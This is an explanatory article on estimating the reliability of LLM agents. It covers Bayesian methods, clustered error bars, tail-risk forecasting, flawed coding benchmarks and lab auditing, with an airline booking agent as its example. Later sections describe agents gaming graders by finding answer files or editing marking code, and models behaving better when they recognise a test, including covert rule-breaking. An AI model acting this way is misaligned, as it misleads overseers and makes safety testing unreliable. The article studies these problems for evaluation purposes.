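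The formula for a confidence limit works for emails as well as for runway images, so 2,995 emails without a failure would again support a limit of one failure in 1,000. But the limit holds only if the emails are independent draws from those the agent will receive, somebody can recognise a failure, and the agent behaves in service as it did in the test. The runway team could meet these conditions with some effort, but all of them are harder to meet for a language model.

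### What is one demand?

A demand is one landing approach for the camera, but for the agent it could be a message, a single step or a passenger's whole request. Suppose the agent takes 200 steps to rebook a tour group, and each step has a 0.1% chance of a mistake that ruins the booking. The agent will then ruin 18% of such bookings, but a supplier who counts each step as a demand would report a failure rate of 0.1%.

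*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual definition of reliability, with tasks as the demands. A task is a series of related prompts with a single goal, and each task starts in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. The paper's reliability model therefore excludes agents whose tasks affect one another. For example, if the booking agent writes a wrong note in a passenger's file on Monday, it may fail on Tuesday because of that note.

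The failure rate also depends on how many attempts the model gets. On 257 Python problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 47.1% of the time when only its first answer counted, and 49.4% when at least one of three answers had to be correct. The single-attempt rate is the relevant one for an agent that can't retry after a mistake, such as cancelling the wrong flight.

### Reliability as a range

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose HIP-LLM, a Bayesian method that divides tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as data science problems in Python. Because assessors can seldom justify one exact prior, they give a range of priors, and the method produces a range of results.

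A simplified step shows how this works. Let μ be the success rate the assessor expected, and ν the weight of that opinion, expressed as a number of imaginary past tasks. After C successes in N tests:

expected success rate = (μν + C) / (ν + N)

Suppose the booking agent answers 45 of 50 baggage questions correctly. Before the test, the assessor expected it to answer between 70% and 95% correctly, and gives that expectation the same weight as 20 test questions. The estimated success rate is then between (14 + 45)/70 and (19 + 45)/70, or 84% and 91%. With 4,500 correct answers out of 5,000, the range would narrow to 89.9% to 90.0%.

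The next step is to weight each kind of task by its share of use. If 80% of requests concern baggage and 20% concern refunds, where the success rate is between 60% and 70%, the overall success rate is between 79% and 87%. The chance of ten correct tasks in a row is then about 10% to 25%.

The full method doesn't fix μ and ν. It gives each a probability distribution, which the results from the whole domain then update, so a subdomain with few tests borrows information from related ones. (The paper's own introductory example, about a coin, understates the effect of the prior. It prints a range of 0.31 to 0.38, but its formula gives 0.29 to 0.43.)

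The researchers tried HIP-LLM on four models, using two sets of programming problems and two sets of reading questions. The table shows the share of tasks each model got right.

| Model | Basic Python (MBPP) | Data science (DS-1000) | Yes/no reading questions (BoolQ) | School reading exams (RACE-H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 44.0% | 49.0% | 89.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 47.1% | 42.0% | 90.9% | 55.2% |
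| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 49.3% | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 44.7% | 48.3% | 88.3% | 85.9% |

Based on these figures, GPT-4o's success rate on reading would fall from 87% to 59% if the share of school exams among the reading questions rose from 10% to 90%. Sonnet's would fall only from 89% to 85%. A customer who doesn't know the mix of tasks can therefore predict GPT-4o's success rate much less precisely than Sonnet's.

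The paper's overall ranking is less dependable. It puts GPT-4o second and gives all four models an expected success rate of at least 80%. But applying the paper's weights to the accuracies in the table gives GPT-4o about 68%, well behind the others, so either the table or the ranking must be wrong.

The researchers also simulated 1,900 test results for a system with a true success rate of 58.6%. Given the correct operational profile, a simple Bayesian estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points, and its 90% interval ran from 54.9% to 60.6%. HIP-LLM's interval was slightly wider, from 54.5% to 61.0%, because the method allows for uncertainty about the prior. When the simple method used the proportions of the test set instead of the true profile, its error rose to 1.3 points. The paper repeats the comparison with 19,000 results, but two of the ranges it prints for HIP-LLM's median cannot be right,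 because they lie wholly below the matching 90% intervals.

Someone has to supply the profile for HIP-LLM. In the experiments with real models, the researchers used benchmark sizes in its place, which they acknowledge isn't suitable for real deployments. The airline could start with last year's emails, but passengers may write differently to an agent that can act at once. Some will also try to trick it into giving refunds and will look for wording that works, so how often that wording appears in old emails is a poor guide to how often the agent will receive it.

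### Ten questions about one passage

Test questions for language models often come in groups, such as several questions about the same text. If a model misreads the text, it may get them all wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how to allow for this. The standard error measures how far a score would typically vary if the evaluator drew new questions. The usual formula treats every question as independent. The clustered version adds a term for questions in the same group:

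clustered error² = usual error² + (1/n²) × Σ (score on question i − average) × (score on question j − average)

Here n is the number of questions, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions within a group. If a model tends to get both questions in a pair right or both wrong, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. Miller, who works at Anthropic, calculated both versions for the company's models. The last column of the table converts the difference into a number of independent questions.

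| Test | Questions | Groups | Usual error (points) | Clustered error (points) | Worth about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 1,000 questions |
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 700 questions |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 2,900 questions |

On DROP, using the clustered standard error widens the 95% interval from about 0.9 points either side of the score to 2.6, which is too wide to distinguish many competing models. Evaluators still typically report the unclustered error, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a program for calculating the clustered one. The unclustered error would also make the airline's interval too narrow if 300 of its test emails came from passengers on one cancelled flight.

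Asking the same question repeatedly helps only up to a point. With K answers per question:

variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance within a question / K) / number of questions

In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, the variance from the choice of questions is 1/12 and the variance from randomness in the model's answers is 1/6. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because repeats reduce only the variance from the answers.

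Evaluators could also remove the randomness by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one. Miller advises against this because it changes the system being tested. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between one third and one across a set of true-or-false questions. The model would score 67% on average at the normal temperature, but 75% at zero, where it always gives its most likely answer. An airline that tested at zero but ran the agent at the normal setting would get a worse agent than the one it tested.

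None of this covers tasks that influence later ones. To study this problem, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked a model 300 questions in a single session, during which the stored conversation grew to about 200 kilobytes. They then raised the assumed success rate on those questions from 91.5% to as much as 94.5% to see how the overall estimate changed. This varies the success rate but still treats successes as independent, so it doesn't show what happens when one mistake leads to another.

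### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A language model can refuse a dangerous request 5,000 times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with 313 harmful requests, such as how to trick people into revealing their bank details. For each request, the study compared the answer a model gave when it always chose the most likely next word with 10,000 answers sampled at the normal temperature. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

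| Model | Likeliest answer only | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small models whose weights anyone can download, so the figures don't transfer to the largest commercial models. Another model judged the answers, and there were so many that even rare mistakes could affect the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would seem to fail on 63% of the requests. The judge must have been more reliable than that on Olmo's answers, but some of the failures in the last column may still be its errors.

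Generating 10,000 answers to every request is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost by making an unsafe copy of the model, which they get by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. They collect k answers from the copy and correct for the fact that it gives harmful ones too often:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ (chance of the answer from the real model / chance of it from the copy)

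The sum covers only the harmful answers. If 500 of 1,000 answers from the copy are harmful, and the real model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them, the estimated risk is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 answers from the real model, the evaluator would have a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answers. In the experiments, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It requires access to the model's internal activity, so a customer who can only send questions over the internet can't use it. Rewording a request, even innocently, could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

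*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to predict the highest chance that any single request will produce an unwanted behaviour, among far more requests than an evaluator can test. The evaluator measures the chance p for each test request, converts it to a score, −log(−log p), and fits a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line to a larger number of requests gives the forecast.

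For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests works once in 100 million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 works once in 10,000. Making ten times as many requests halved the exponent of the risk, from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴. If the line stays straight, the worst of 10,000 requests will work once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested this on models from Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 families, using requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the settings they tried for the worst request, 72% of forecasts were that accurate. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest.

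Most of these experiments measured the chance of one particular sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. The method was then right 75% of the time about whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

An error of a factor of ten is acceptable if the forecast is one in a billion and the limit is one in 1,000, but not if the two are close. The forecasts have no confidence limits. The longest ones covered about a thousand times as many requests as the test, whereas popular models answer billions of requests a day. Jones and colleagues also assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which is not true when an attacker learns from each refusal.

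### Faulty tests of coding ability

Computer code should be one of the easiest things to grade, because a program can run it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, a model must change the code so that it passes a set of hidden tests. Experts reviewed the problems to remove faulty ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In one case, the tests required a function called get_annotation, which the problem description did not mention, so a correct solution that used another name would fail.

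OpenAI chose problems that its model found hard, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500. But the 82 faulty problems alone make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that wrote a correct solution every time might score only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

Other errors raised the scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. For one, its written reasoning mentioned release notes that described the parameter the hidden tests required. OpenAI then used another model to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. All three had evidently seen part of the test during training. The same kind of data leakage can inflate the test scores of image classifiers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark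 independently, also labels it "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human check found 200 broken tasks, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. Both looked only at 286 tasks that a filter had flagged, so they would have missed any faults in the other tasks.

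The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all tasks must be broken ones that the models passed. Weak tests are one explanation for these passes. The engineers judged that the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks was a test that an incomplete solution could pass.

The runway team could re-examine every image on which the network and the label disagreed. Re-examining every program that fails its tests would similarly catch correct programs that the tests reject, but not incomplete ones that they accept. The booking agent is even harder to grade, because software can check whether it changed the right flight, but a person has to decide whether its email misled the passenger.

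### When the model games the score

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting how the evaluator marks it, for instance by finding the expected answers in a file or changing the marking program. The evaluator then has to decide whether that counts as a success.

How evaluators score cheating can greatly change a test's result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, summarises an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating. Running more tests would not settle which estimate to use.

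For the airline, cheating counts as failure because an agent that marks a complaint as resolved without reading it leaves the passenger's problem unsolved. But a score that counts cheating as failure doesn't show whether the agent could have done the task without cheating, which a regulator worried about dangerous abilities might want to know.

Even an undisputed time horizon is weak evidence of dependability, because it is the length of task at which the agent fails half the time. If halving the length of a task doubles the odds of success, an agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less.

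### A model that recognises the test

All test-based estimates assume that a system behaves in service as it did in the test. A language model can break this assumption by behaving better in tests than in service, which makes the estimates too optimistic. Its training data includes a great deal of text about AI testing, so it can recognise an artificial scenario, such as a made-up company with three employees and an unlocked safe, as a likely test. If it has learned in training that evaluators penalise certain actions, it may avoid them only when a scenario looks like a test.

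Let r be the share of tests that the model recognises, and suppose it never fails on those. If the tests are otherwise typical of its use:

failure rate in tests = (1 − r) × failure rate in use

Suppose an agent fails on 1% of real requests but recognises nine tests in ten and passes all of those. It will fail on only 0.1% of tests. A run of 2,995 tests without a failure would then support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate in service, not 0.1%. If the agent recognises every test, the run supports no limit, however long it is. The airline doesn't know r, the share of tests its agent recognises.

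Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported evidence of this problem in September 2025. They had trained models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from a user. In their tests, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models' written reasoning also more often included statements that they were being evaluated. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased the models' awareness of being evaluated and more common when they reduced it. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests, though this may not account for all of it.

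Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, ideally by using recorded requests from real customers. A model can't distinguish a test from real use if it receives exactly the same text in both. This works for a single answer, but an agent acts on its surroundings, and the airline can't let it cancel real flights in a test. The airline needs a copy of its booking system, and any difference between the copy and the original could reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

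Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning and analyse separately the tests in which it mentions being evaluated. If the model fails much more often in the remaining tests, the overall failure rate is too low an estimate. But a model may recognise a test without writing that down, so the absence of such remarks doesn't show that r is zero. Evaluators can instead suppress the signs of recognition inside the model, much as Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe. The result then applies to an altered model, and the change may affect more than its awareness of being tested.

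The remaining option is to count failures in service. The airline could have staff approve or reject every change the agent proposes for the first few thousand requests, and record the rejections. These requests come from the real operational profile. But the agent might behave differently once nobody is checking, so the airline should also inspect a random sample afterwards, without revealing to the agent which cases it has chosen.

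### Updates that the customer doesn't see

The airline would probably rent its language model over the internet. The supplier could then change the weights, the hidden instructions that accompany each request or the filters on the answers without renaming the product. The airline's test results could then be out of date without the airline knowing. Version control linked the runway camera's tested network to the one on the aircraft, but the airline can't inspect the supplier's computers to confirm that it is still using the language model it tested.

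An organization using a vendor's agent can ask for a fixed version and a contract that requires notice of changes, and it can keep testing the agent itself. Suppose the agent normally fails on 1% of requests, and staff check 500 randomly chosen cases every night. They would expect five failures and might raise an alarm at ten or more, which would produce about one false alarm a month. If an update doubled the failure rate, the chance of an alarm on the first night would be only 54%. Nightly checks therefore catch large changes quickly but can take longer to catch small ones, and a target of one failure in 1,000 would require far more cases.

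### What can outsiders check about the laboratories?

Since test evidence is weaker for language models, evidence about how the developers built them should matter more. Most of this evidence comes from the developers. A laboratory typically releases a new model with a system card, which describes the model's tests, known risks and safeguards. The laboratory usually decides what to test and what to publish. An avionics supplier, by contrast, has to meet a standard's objectives and show its records to an authority.

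The table shows how much an outsider can verify without the laboratory's help.

| Claim | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| The model's score on a public benchmark | Most of it, by running the same test on the released model |
| The model had not seen the test questions in training | Only the opposite, if the model reproduces the answers |
| The results of private tests before release | Nothing, without access to the tests and that version of the model |
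| How the laboratory selected its data and trained the model | Very little, without its records |
| The model in service is the one the laboratory tested | Large differences in behaviour, but not small ones |

Epoch AI, for example, does the first kind of check by running SWE-bench Verified on its own equipment, using the 484 problems it could get to work there. OpenAI did the second kind when it questioned Claude and Gemini. It had no access to its competitors' training records but could still show that their models had seen some of the problems. If OpenAI had found no sign of this, that would have been only weak evidence that the models' training data was clean.

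Errors in public tests can also affect a laboratory's safety decisions. OpenAI uses results from such tests when it applies its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, and warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases. Tests that understate a model's ability by rejecting correct answers are more dangerous here than tests that overstate it, because the laboratory may apply weaker safeguards than the model needs.

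Outside auditors can check more if the laboratory gives them access. They can run private tests on the version intended for release, read the model's reasoning and compare the system card with the internal records. Their independence depends on the terms of that access. An auditor who sees only the tests that the laboratory selected can confirm that it reported them accurately, but can't discover what it omitted. METR's two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of 24 depending on the scoring choices, which shows the value of publishing those choices along with the result.

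In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training of the most capable ("frontier") models continues. A safety case for the runway camera concerns a finished network that an assessor can test. Before a training run, the trained weights don't exist yet, and results from an earlier model don't automatically transfer to them. The case would have to rest mainly on process evidence, such as how the laboratory isolates the model from the internet, what it measures during training and which results would make it stop. An outside reviewer could inspect the isolation and try to break it before the run begins. It is harder to check in advance whether the laboratory would stop, but the reviewer could ask for the limits in writing and later compare them with the training logs.
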